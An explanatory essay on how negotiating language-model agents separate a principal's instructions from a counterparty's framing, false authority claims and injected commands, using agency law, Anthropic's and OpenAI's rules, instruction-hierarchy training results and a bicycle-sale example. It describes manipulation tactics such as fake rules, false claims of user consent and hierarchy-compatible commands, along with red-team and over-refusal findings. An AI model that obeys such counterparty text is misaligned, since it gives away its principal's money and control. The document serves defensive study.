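# Separating principal instructions from counterparty-supplied framing in negotiating language-model agents

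## Who speaks to a negotiating agent, and what must it keep apart?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps on someone's behalf. Some of these agents negotiate, for example by haggling over second-hand goods, disputing a bill with customer service or asking for a better salary. The other side may be a person or another agent. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents that search, bargain and buy for people to dramatically cut the cost of doing business in digital markets. They say users trade off the quality of decisions against the effort they save.

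A negotiating agent reads text from a *principal*, a party it acts for and whose instructions it should follow, and from the *counterparty*, the other side of the negotiation, whose instructions it has no duty to follow. The two sides have conflicting interests, but their text reaches the model through the same channel. The question is whether an agent can have both *steerability*, meaning that its conduct changes as its principal asks, and *framing invariance*, meaning that its decisions stay the same when only the counterparty's way of presenting the deal changes. These properties can conflict because steerability depends on the model's responsiveness to text, including text the counterparty writes.

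### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next one, adds it to the end and repeats. A conversation must therefore be converted into a single token sequence. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a language model from Japan, explains that a chat template does this conversion, and that whoever designs the template must decide how to represent the speakers and how to separate one message from the next.

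Most templates tag each message with a *role* that marks where it came from: system, developer, user or tool. System and developer messages usually hold standing instructions from whoever built the application. A user message holds what someone types into the chat, and a tool message holds what comes back when the agent searches a website or opens an inbox.

The tags are also tokens, and their effect on a model depends on how it was trained. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experimental study of role tags, lists the opening and closing markers of several models, and the token sequences for the same role are entirely different across model families. OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss models will not work correctly with any message format other than the one it made for them.

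Designers also disagree about which kinds of text should have their own tag. The PLaMo team considered two layouts for tasks that come with material to work on. One put the instruction in the system role and the material in the user role. The other put the instruction in the user role and the material in a separate role called "input". The text itself did not determine the choice, and the team chose the second layout, which matched the data from the model's earlier training.

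Databases have had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is data, so that the database engine never runs that part as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that language models lack an equivalent because they only predict the next token and don't separate data from instructions internally. The agency therefore thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent *prompt injection*, meaning instructions placed in material the model reads to make it do what its principal did not ask. This argument is about how the models are built, and only experiments can show how well training can teach a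 model to treat tagged text differently.

### Developer, user and counterparty

The law has long dealt with people who bargain for others. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, set out the common-law picture, which has three players: the principal, the agent, and the third party with whom the agent deals. A negotiating language-model agent fits it with one complication, since it usually has two principals. The *developer* builds the application and writes its standing instructions. The *user* is the person who wants something sold, bought or settled. The counterparty stands where the law puts the third party. (The companies that train the models have written rules of their own on how these parties rank.)

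Two legal ideas, actual authority and apparent authority, carry over well to negotiating agents. Actual authority lets an agent do what the principal has indicated, including what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an assistant whose boss tells them to get an urgent document to an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning, with no other directions. The assistant picks an overnight courier at $150 over rivals at $100 and $75. The boss has probably given the assistant implied authority to do so, because a reasonable person in that position could believe the boss would consent. Under apparent authority, courts will sometimes hold a principal to a deal that the agent had no actual authority to make, if a third party reasonably believed the agent had it. But that belief must trace back to something the principal did or let pass,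 so a third party cannot create authority just by announcing it.

The other idea is the duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The law relies on this duty because no principal can spell out every wish in advance.

Agency law fits software less well on enforcement. Legal agency requires consent from both sides, and software cannot consent. A disloyal human agent may lose pay or face punitive damages, but those threats do not deter a program. If a human agent conceals the principal's existence, the law makes the agent a party to the contract, a remedy that is useless when the agent is software. Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law works better as a specification of goals to meet and harms to avoid, with engineering supplying the means. They also find that computer science's current account of agents leaves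 out loyalty, and they want alignment training to include it.

When a negotiating agent fails, a person or a company bears the loss. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline refused to honour the discount and argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

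Role tags are useful clues to who wrote a message, but they are sometimes wrong, and they often don't match the legal parties. When a shop puts a sales agent on its website, the buyer types into the chat window, so the counterparty's words are tagged "user" and the seller's wishes are in the system message. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, the employees' interview answers shaped each agent's system message, and no human stepped in once trading began. An agent that collects messages from a marketplace will usually see the buyer's words under the tag "tool". When a user pastes the buyer's email into the chat, the counterparty's text appears under a principal's tag.

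### A bicycle for sale

Suppose a user asks an agent to sell a used bicycle for at least $60 and to keep a friendly tone. Those goals and limits are the agent's *mandate*. The $60 is the user's *reservation price*, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to none. It depends on the user's *outside option*, which is what the user has if the talks fail. Here, that is a neighbour's promise to buy the bicycle for $60. If the neighbour raised the offer to $70, the user would have reason to raise the minimum to $70, but only the user can change that number in the mandate.

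A buyer appears who would pay up to $80, but the agent does not know that figure. A party's *surplus* is what it gains from a deal compared with having no deal. At a price of *p* dollars, the user's surplus is *p* − 60 and the buyer's is 80 − *p*. These always add up to $20, so a price between $60 and $80 only determines how the parties divide that sum. At $70 each side gains $10, while at $63 the user gains $3 and the buyer gains $17.

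If the user's floor is $60 and a counterparty talks the agent down from $70 to $63, the counterparty has taken 70% of the user's surplus, even though the agent has stayed within its mandate. A check that only compares the price with the floor would pass the deal.

Now the buyer sends a single message with six things in it:

- an offer of $55 in cash tonight;
- a remark that the chain and brake pads look worn;
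- a marketplace rule that obliges sellers to take the first cash offer;
- a description of the sale as a "community swap";
- a story about a lost job and a long walk to the new one;
- a report that the user has already agreed to $55.

The rule does not exist, and the user has agreed to nothing. The remark about wear may well be true.

| Part of the message | What it is from the buyer | What the same words would be from a principal |
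|---|---|---|
| $55 in cash tonight | Offer | A new target price |
| Worn chain and brake pads | Evidence | A fact about the goods, from someone who has ridden the bicycle |
| Rule on the first cash offer | Command | A standing instruction, if the developer runs the marketplace |
| "Community swap" | Framing (a label) | Guidance on how the user wants to trade |
| Lost job, long walk | Framing (a persona cue) | A reason for a discount the user wants to give |
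| The user has agreed to $55 | False authority | A change to the mandate |

*Framing* here means a way of presenting a deal that leaves its payoffs unchanged. A *label* names the situation or one of the parties. Calling a sale a "community swap" still leaves the user with the same $55 and no bicycle. A *persona cue* signals who the speaker is or who the agent should be, such as claimed rank, hardship or kinship. A counterparty can use either one to exploit the user's own wish for a friendly tone. That wish has nothing to do with price, but a model can slide from sounding kind to giving money away.

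The categories can overlap. The hardship story might also be evidence, since someone short of money may have a lower reservation price. It is weak evidence, because anyone can tell such a story whether or not it is true, and this buyer would in fact pay up to $80. The story would also affect the payoffs if the user cared who ended up with the bicycle, as some users do, but the agent would need some sign of that from the user and could not infer it from the buyer's appeal.

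A good agent should take the remark about wear most seriously. If it is true, other buyers will notice the wear too, so holding out for $78 looks less promising. The neighbour's $60 and the floor are unchanged. An agent that learned to ignore everything from the counterparty except the number would be safe from the false rule but would bargain badly.

A filter cannot reliably sort such messages by wording alone, removing orders, emotional appeals and claims of permission before the agent reads the rest. The right-hand column of the table shows most of the reason. "The seller accepts $55" is false when the buyer writes it and a valid instruction when the user does, but the words are the same in both cases.

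Grammar doesn't help the agent much, because people often phrase an offer as an order ("take $55 and I'll come by tonight"), and a buyer can state the invented rule as a fact about how the site works. A filter that deleted imperatives would remove the offer and keep the rule. The agent also can't tell from the message alone whether the marketplace has such a rule or whether the user agreed, so it has to check both elsewhere. The hardship story's relevance depends on what this particular user wants, and another seller's agent might rightly treat the same story differently.

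### Why Anthropic is asking law firms

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how an agent should represent a client in a negotiation. According to two people with knowledge of the matter, cited in the Swedish journalist Colliander's summary, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), describes the aim as developing "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. All of this rests on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

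Anthropic had already run markets of its own, including *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents haggled over books for employees in six offices. Colliander recounts that the researchers compared the agents to human intermediaries. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

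Three of the ideas that Anthropic is reportedly considering apply directly to the buyer's message. The first is a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The agent could check the claim that the user had agreed to $55 against this document, which would help only if the agent gave the document more weight than the claim. The second is how often an agent should check back with the user. A single question would expose the false claim, but frequent questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent sell the bicycle. The third is how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming, in the source's word, "paranoid". The agent needs enough suspicion to reject an invented rule, but not so much that it dismisses a true remark about the brakes.

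## What should the agent do with a counterparty's words?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published general rules on whose instructions their models should follow, and those rules cover the other side of a negotiation. The two companies largely agree that a counterparty's instructions have no authority by default. Their rules help much less when a counterparty gives no instructions but describes a poor price so that it sounds fair.

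### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training and concedes that the trained model may not always live up to it. Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators (Anthropic's word for developers) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, though users have some entitlements that no operator can override.

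All other text comes from non-principals. The constitution's example of a *non-principal agent* is an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that negotiates for one person while Claude negotiates for another. Claude need not follow that agent's instructions. Tool results, search results and shared documents are *conversational inputs*, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account when it decides how to do what the user wants, rather than simply carry them out.

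In the bicycle example, the agent then treats the buyer's rule about the first cash offer as a claim that such a rule exists, which it can check on the marketplace's site. If the rule isn't there, the buyer is probably keen to close tonight, and the buyer's other claims deserve less trust. An agent that deleted the sentence would not have learned this.

Askell and colleagues also separate the people whose instructions count from the people whose interests count, and place a counterparty only in the second group. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests. An agent that followed this would not invent a rival buyer at $75 or deny the wear if the buyer asked about the brake pads. It could presumably still keep the $60 floor to itself, since volunteering it would help the buyer at the user's expense.

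The buyer's lost job is harder to deal with. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals, and someone who has lost a job and now walks a long way to work deserves some sympathy. Claude could show it with a kind reply or with $5 off, though the user would bear the discount. The clause about not representing the other side's interests favors the kind reply. But Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and the constitution doesn't say how much a considerate negotiator may give away. Buyers who want a discount therefore have good reason to test how much sympathy will get them.

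Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and it may become suspicious once an agent is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. This partly answers the worry about "paranoid" agents, because suspicion depends on how the other agent behaves. The weakness is that a skilled manipulator stays polite, and the phrase "community swap" doesn't look hostile.

The constitution also says Claude should be wary of giving more than user-level trust to unverified text in a user's turn that purports to come from the operator or Anthropic. Claude can be less wary of a request for more caution, because it would accept such a request from a user anyway. The constitution's example is a request not to curse, which harms nobody, but in a negotiation a request for restraint can cost money. A fake platform notice that asked the agent not to mention other offers, for privacy's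 sake, would sound cautious but would stop the agent from bringing up the neighbour's $60.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Next are system instructions from OpenAI, then developer instructions, user instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside anyone's message.

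These details come from the October 2025 version. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Mowshowitz also sees a growing contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

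OpenAI wants its models to treat instructions in untrusted text as information, much as Anthropic does, unless someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to the text. In one example, a developer tells a shop's assistant to adapt its style to a customer's written preferences but ignore anything in them that would affect substance. The preferences ask for a set closing phrase and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The correct reply uses the phrase and refuses free shipping. A bicycle seller could similarly let the buyer choose the language and the meeting place, but not the price.

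Users often delegate authority without saying so. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature, for example, usually expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. When delegation is implicit, the model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user prominently that it has done so. An agent selling a bicycle can therefore follow a buyer's instruction to "meet me at the station at six". "Accept $61" is just as relevant to the sale, so the agent must also recognize that a seller who lets the buyer choose the meeting time hasn't given up control of the price.

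Another rule applies to the buyer's false report that the user has agreed to $55. OpenAI wants the agent and the user to share a clear *scope of autonomy*, which covers such things as how much the agent may spend and when it must stop for approval. Only the original user or developer can change that scope. If the scope records the $60 floor, the buyer's report doesn't change the floor unless the user confirms it.

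Suppose the user copies the buyer's whole message into the chat. In the chain of command, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so an agent that read the pasted claim of a $55 deal as the user's latest instruction would drop the $60 floor. OpenAI asks the model to work out where pasted material begins and ends, to treat it as if it were in quotation marks, and to ask where possible before acting on any of it.

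Anthropic and OpenAI both count a buyer on a shop's website as a principal when the buyer has the user's role. Askell and colleagues say outright that a party's role in the conversation decides whether Claude should treat it as an operator or a user. In OpenAI's example, a developer has authorised a bot to offer deals on cars, and a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The bot should refuse because the demand conflicts with what the developer implicitly wants.

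This case is easy because the price is $1. It would be harder if the developer had listed a minimum price for each car and a buyer asked to pay exactly that, because the request would break no stated limit and only the developer's unstated wish to earn more would count against it. Where OpenAI's software offers a block marked as untrusted text, the developer could avoid the problem by passing the buyer's messages to the model inside it, so that they carried no authority.

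### Obeying any command that fits

A paper by OpenAI researchers uses a slightly different rule, and the difference matters a good deal in a negotiation. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, train a model to respect an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of sources that decides whose instruction wins when two conflict. Their order is system, developer, user, tool. Each role's instructions define a set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that the *i*-th role accepts, counting down from the top. The model narrows its options one role at a time:

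Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model takes the responses that satisfy the higher roles and keeps only those that also satisfy the next role down. If none do, it ignores the lower role's instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No response can satisfy both, so the model refuses the user.

Now apply the rule to the bicycle, with the buyer's messages arriving through a tool that reads the marketplace inbox.

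1. The developer's message asks for lawful sales and polite language. Most responses survive.
2. The user's message asks for a friendly tone and at least $60. The agent may still accept $61, counter at $78, ask a question or walk away, as long as it does so nicely.
3. The tool message contains the buyer's words: "accept $61". One of the remaining responses is a friendly acceptance at $61. The intersection is not empty, so the agent must choose from it.

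Read literally, the rule makes the agent sell for $61 to someone who would have paid $80, so the user gains only $1 of the $20 surplus. The rule protects the user only from prices below the floor. If the buyer had written "accept $55", the rule would have worked, because no response can both accept $55 and respect a $60 floor.

A buyer who understood this could do even better by first telling the agent to state its minimum, which the mandate doesn't forbid. The buyer could then tell it to accept $60, which would leave the user with no surplus.

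Guo and colleagues wrote the rule to settle conflicts, and they describe tool messages as untrusted. They measure robustness as the share of prompts on which a response satisfies the highest-priority constraints when lower-priority instructions conflict with them. This measure doesn't cover hostile instructions that are compatible with everything above them. Following compatible instructions is right when they come from users. For example, a developer's recipe app should answer in French if a user asks it to. But following compatible instructions becomes a problem when they come from the lowest-priority source, which for a negotiating agent is often its opponent.

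The user could partly fix this by adding "get the highest price you can". "Accept $61" would then conflict with the mandate whenever the agent thought it could do better. But unlike a price floor, that instruction doesn't define a set of acceptable responses. Whether $61 is the highest available price depends on the buyer's limit, which the agent doesn't know, and on how likely the buyer is to leave. A short program can check that a price is at least $60, but it can't check from the transcript that the agent bargained well.

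A simpler rule gives the counterparty no authority, so the agent doesn't narrow its permitted responses any further after the user's message. The buyer's words can still change what the agent believes, such as whether the buyer is now offering $61. The agent then picks the permitted response it expects to serve the user best.

That response might still be to accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is considering a counter-offer of $70, and that a buyer who dislikes it will leave for good. The user would then sell to the neighbour for $60 and gain nothing. If the buyer accepts the counter-offer with probability *q*, countering has an expected surplus of 10*q* dollars, against a certain $1 from accepting $61. Countering is better whenever *q* is above 0.1. The agent should therefore nearly always counter, but it could be right to accept if the buyer has made it very clear that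 $61 is final.

### A frame commands nothing

Suppose the agent follows the stricter rule perfectly. The buyer offers $63, calls the sale a "community swap" and says nothing more. If the buyer had made the same offer without that label, the agent would have held out and sold for $72. Instead, it decides that $63 is in the spirit of a community swap and accepts.

The agent gave away $9 that it would otherwise have won for the user, yet it does not seem to have broken a rule. The price is above the floor, and the agent was honest and considerate. The buyer gave no instruction for the agent to disregard, claimed no permission and did not pretend to be the user.

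OpenAI comes closest to a prohibition in a passage that tells the model not to let lower-level content influence how it interprets higher-level principles. The passage covers orders to ignore previous instructions, moral appeals (such as a claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies), logical arguments about how the model should read its rules, and attempts to confuse it into playing a different persona. One could stretch this to cover the bicycle example by arguing that the user wanted a good price and the label led the agent to reinterpret what a good price was.

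That seems a fair reading of the rule's purpose, but the rule is hard for the model to follow. The model can notice a moral appeal and decline to be moved by it, because the appeal looks like an argument. A label is harder to notice because it looks like a description.

OpenAI's revision of October 2026 comes a little closer. Mowshowitz reports that it lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, and quotes a passage about models guessing what people want. Under that passage, a model may help a user reflect, but its guess about where that reflection will lead doesn't count as the user's decision. An agent that thinks this user would surely knock off $5 for someone out of work should therefore ask first. But this only helps if the agent recognises that it is guessing, which it won't if it has simply come to see $63 as a decent price.

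### Measuring both properties

Since the rules don't settle the matter, one has to look at what an agent does when only the framing changes. Three things go into such a test:

- the mandate, *m*;
- the payoff-relevant content, *x*, such as the buyer's offers, the condition of the bicycle and the neighbour's promise;
- the counterparty's framing, *f*.

Let *U*(*m*, *x*, *f*) be the principal's average surplus over many repeated negotiations, counting a negotiation that ends without a deal as zero. The definition uses an average because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same agent can get different prices from the same buyer.

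The *framing gap* is the change in surplus when only the framing changes:

framing gap = *U*(*m*, *x*, plain) − *U*(*m*, *x*, framed).

A positive gap means the framing cost the principal money. A negative gap is also a failure of invariance, because the wording changed the decision even though the principal came out ahead. With several framings, reporting each gap separately is better than averaging them, because a label that costs the principal $5 and another that gains $5 would average to zero.

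The *steering effect* is how far the agent's conduct moves in the direction the principal asked for when the mandate changes and *x* and *f* stay fixed. The right measure depends on the request. It might be the average price for a new price floor, or a rating of tone for a request to be warmer. A test that uses surplus must calculate it from the same reservation price throughout, unless the user's outside option has actually changed.

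Here is an invented example with three agents. In half of the negotiations, the user asks for the best price. In the other half, the user wants a quick sale and will accept less to get one. The floor is always $60, and for simplicity every negotiation ends in a deal. The table gives average prices.

| Agent | Best price, plain wording | Best price, "community swap" | Quick sale, plain wording | Quick sale, "community swap" |
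|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliable | $72 | $65 | $64 | $63 |
| Fixed | $70 | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Discerning | $72 | $72 | $64 | $64 |

With the best-price mandate, the pliable agent's surplus falls from $12 to $5 when the buyer uses the label, a framing gap of $7. When the buyer uses plain wording, the agent responds well to its user, whose request for a quick sale lowers the price by $8. When the buyer uses the label, the same request lowers the price by only $2, because the agent has already given away most of the discount. The user therefore loses money and most of their control over the agent because of the buyer's framing.

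The fixed agent has no framing gap, but it also has no steering effect, and it keeps haggling for a user who only wanted to get rid of the bicycle. Measuring the framing gap alone would miss this failure, and would give a perfect score even to an agent that refused every deal. The discerning agent has a framing gap of zero and a steering effect of $8, which is the combination a principal should want.

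Real results would be noisier. If prices have a standard deviation of $5 and each cell has 50 negotiations, the difference between two cells has a standard error of $1, so a $7 gap would be clear but a $1 gap could easily be chance. The comparison should also count failed deals, because an agent that sells for $72 half the time and loses the buyer the other half has an average surplus of $6, which is worse than selling for $67 every time.

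### When a label is also evidence

Some labels and appeals contain information about the payoffs, so requiring an agent to ignore them all would be a mistake.

Suppose the bicycle really is on a neighbourhood exchange where people expect to pay very little. Other buyers there will also offer less, so holding out for $78 is a worse plan than it would be on an ordinary marketplace. An agent that learned this from the words "community swap" and lowered its target would be reasoning well. The label would also matter if the user had said neighbours should get a discount.

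A framing test therefore has to ensure that the label gives the agent no new information. The simplest way is to tell the agent the relevant facts in every condition: the listing is on an ordinary marketplace, similar bicycles sell for about $75, and the user doesn't care who buys this one. Any change in price under the "community swap" label is then a framing gap. If the test omits these facts, the agent might lower its price because it made a sensible inference from the label or because it is suggestible, and the experimenter can't tell which.

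This gives a weaker and better standard than full invariance. The agent should make the same decision after either of two messages if both justify the same beliefs about the facts the user cares about. Its decision may change only as much as a difference in those beliefs warrants.

Under the standard, the same words can also count for more from one source than from another. A notice from the marketplace that a listing belongs to its community exchange is fairly good evidence about local prices, because the marketplace has little to gain from a false notice. The same statement from a buyer is much weaker evidence.

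### When talk deserves weight

How much weaker depends on what the buyer would have said if the claim were false. By Bayes' rule, hearing a message multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

probability of the message if the claim is true ÷ probability of the message if the claim is false.

If a counterparty would be equally likely to send a message whether its claim were true or false, the message should not change what the agent believes. Anyone can tell a hardship story, so a counterparty is almost as likely to tell one when it is false as when it is true.

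The remark about the chain and brake pads is better evidence. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the parts are worn. Suppose also that buyers mention wear 80% of the time when the parts are worn, but only 10% of the time when they aren't, since the seller can go and look. The likelihood ratio is then eight, and the remark raises the probability of wear from 30% to about 77%. If buyers claimed wear 80% of the time whether or not the parts were worn, the agent should stay at 30%. The agent can also ask the user to check the chain, which settles the matter.

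Many claims in a negotiation are impossible to check, and making them carries no direct penalty. Economists call this *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic analysis, in which a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not, and says something about it before the receiver acts. In the standard example, the fact is a number *t*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to *t*, while the sender wants the action to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* measures how far apart their interests are.

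If *b* is zero, the sender can report *t* and the receiver can believe it. If *b* is positive, exact honesty breaks down, because a receiver who believed every report would give the sender a reason to exaggerate, but vague reports can still be credible. For example, when *b* = 0.1, there is a stable arrangement in which the sender says "low" if *t* is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. At *t* = 0.3 the sender's ideal action is 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the sender never gains by switching words. As *b* grows, the reports must get vaguer, and once *b* reaches one quarter the sender can convey nothing.

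Even an interested party's words can deserve some weight, depending on how far that party's interests agree with the listener's on the particular subject. The agent can believe a buyer who says that six o'clock suits better than five, because both sides want to turn up at the same time. It is also useful to hear that the buyer would rather have the lock thrown in than get $5 off. The buyer might exaggerate, but both sides gain if the agent learns which concession is worth more to the buyer and costs the user less.

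Buyers' and sellers' interests conflict most directly over price. A buyer with a limit of $65 and a buyer with a limit of $80 both want to pay as little as possible. If saying "I can't go above $65" reliably brought the price down, both would say it, and the agent couldn't tell from the statement which buyer it was facing.

Even here the conclusion depends on what the buyer stands to lose. Suppose the buyer knows that the neighbour has raised the offer to $70. A buyer who claims a limit of $65, and is believed, loses the bicycle. Someone who could pay $80 now has a reason not to make that claim, while someone whose limit really is $65 loses nothing by being honest, so the same claim has become decent evidence of the buyer's limit.

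## How are models trained to rank the sources of their instructions?

An agent can weigh a buyer's claims sensibly only if it can read a buyer's command without carrying it out. Developers have trained models to do this since 2024. Before that, models often gave a sentence on a web page as much weight as the developer's standing instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

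### Answering as if the instruction weren't there

A team at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's message highest, the user's below it, and text from tools and web pages lowest. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that a developer set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but should ignore or refuse a request to become a gardening helper.

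Wallace and colleagues used language models to generate training examples of compatible and incompatible instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request in one place. For incompatible instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

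For web pages, a second model was trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It was rewarded for writing instructions that confused the first model when inserted into search results. The first model then learned to answer as though the inserted text were absent.

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had the same general training but no conflicts. Robustness rose on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. Describing the ranking in a system message without the training helped far less. The main drawback was some *over-refusal*, in which the model turned down harmless requests, mostly ones that resembled attacks.

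The team assumed that every instruction in text from tools was illegitimate, and listed this as something to refine later. For a negotiating agent, this assumption is the weak point. If a buyer writes "accept $61", an agent that answers as if the sentence weren't there won't know that the buyer has just offered $61.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, explain why no fixed rule for handling tool text is adequate. Suppose an email asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, the agent should only report what the email says. If the user has asked the agent to reply to new emails, it should act on the request unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids sharing project details. A negotiating agent is nearly always in the second situation, because the user sent it to respond to the buyer.

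### How IH-Challenge works

In March 2026 Guo and colleagues, whose ranking rule would have an agent accept $61 if nobody above the buyer objected, released a training set called IH-Challenge. The obvious recipe is to give a model two conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this can go wrong:

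- The model may break the higher-ranked instruction because the task is too hard, even though it understands the ranking.
- Developers often let another language model decide who won, and that judge makes mistakes.
- The model may find a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

The judge can make basic mistakes. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a system message instructed the model to label a text "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and an attacker told it to capitalise the label. The model correctly answered "positive" in lower case, but the judge ruled that the attacker had won.

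The dataset has a design principle for each problem. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, a short Python program grades every answer, and the tasks vary enough that no single trick earns a high reward on all of them. They come in four families:

- *Single-constraint* tasks set one rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, writing only valid JSON or including the word "kiwi".
- *Multi-constraint* tasks combine two to six of these rules.
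- *Input-conditioned* tasks ask the model to find something in a message and report it in a strict format. For example, it might have to name the last city mentioned, choosing from a list of seven.
- *Anti-overrefusal* tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden. A model that guards a PIN might get a request for a dummy PIN to use in testing, and it fails if it refuses.

Each task has a higher-ranked message, an empty slot for a lower-ranked one, and a grading program. An attack can only go into the lower-ranked slot, so the correct behaviour doesn't depend on what the attack says, and the team could write the grading program in advance. For example, to check that a model has kept a PIN secret, the program only has to search the reply for four digits.

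During training, a second language model without safety guardrails, the attacker, fills the slot. It drafts a message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, the defender, checks whether the grader passed the reply, and revises. When the attacker stops or runs out of tries, its final draft becomes the training example. The defender then answers it several times, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that pass. The attacker is not trained, but its attacks still get harder because it tests each draft against a defender that keeps improving.

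### What it did for GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues applied this training to GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R, which OpenAI describes as an internal model.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System–user conflicts | 84% | 95% |
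| Developer–user conflicts | 83% | 95% |
| System–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Injected instructions, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Injected instructions, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The row on developer–user conflicts matters most for a shop's sales agent, since the buyer writes in the user role. The rows on injected instructions are closer to the bicycle sale, where the buyer's words arrive through a tool. I give the perfect score less weight than the others because it comes from a fixed set of attacks, and the gain on CyberSecEval 2 was only three points. Performance on system–developer conflicts didn't improve. A counterparty seldom writes in either of those roles, but the result would matter if a developer told an agent to lie about the goods and the system message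 forbade it.

The test with adaptive attackers is the most realistic. The researchers hired 127 remote workers, who could revise their attacks after each failure. For each combination of model and task type, the workers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. They made an average of 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one, while their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. A buyer haggling over one bicycle won't get 52 attempts, but a buyer's AI agent that deals with hundreds of sellers might if many of them use the same model.

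The researchers also reversed the reward to train an attacker against a frozen copy of GPT-5-Mini-R. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. A model that stays the same after release will therefore become more vulnerable to attackers who can keep training against it.

OpenAI's summary puts the last two rows of the table under the heading "No capability regressions". The heading fits the science and maths tests in the same group, where scores barely moved, but not the five-point drop in win rate. The win rate comes from a private set of economically valuable questions meant to resemble real ChatGPT use, and the preference score measures response style. Both could matter to an agent that has to keep a buyer talking.

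The fourth task family reduced over-refusal. When Guo and colleagues removed these anti-overrefusal tasks, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Choosing a model on robustness alone would therefore have meant choosing the worse one. The equivalent in a negotiation is an agent that treats ordinary buyers as attackers and loses sales.

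### Reasoning about rank before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, November 2025) uses this reasoning to teach the ranking. The system message tells the model to think step by step about how that message relates to the user's request, and to put the system message first if the two conflict. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model if its final answer obeys the system message, and a program can check whether it does.

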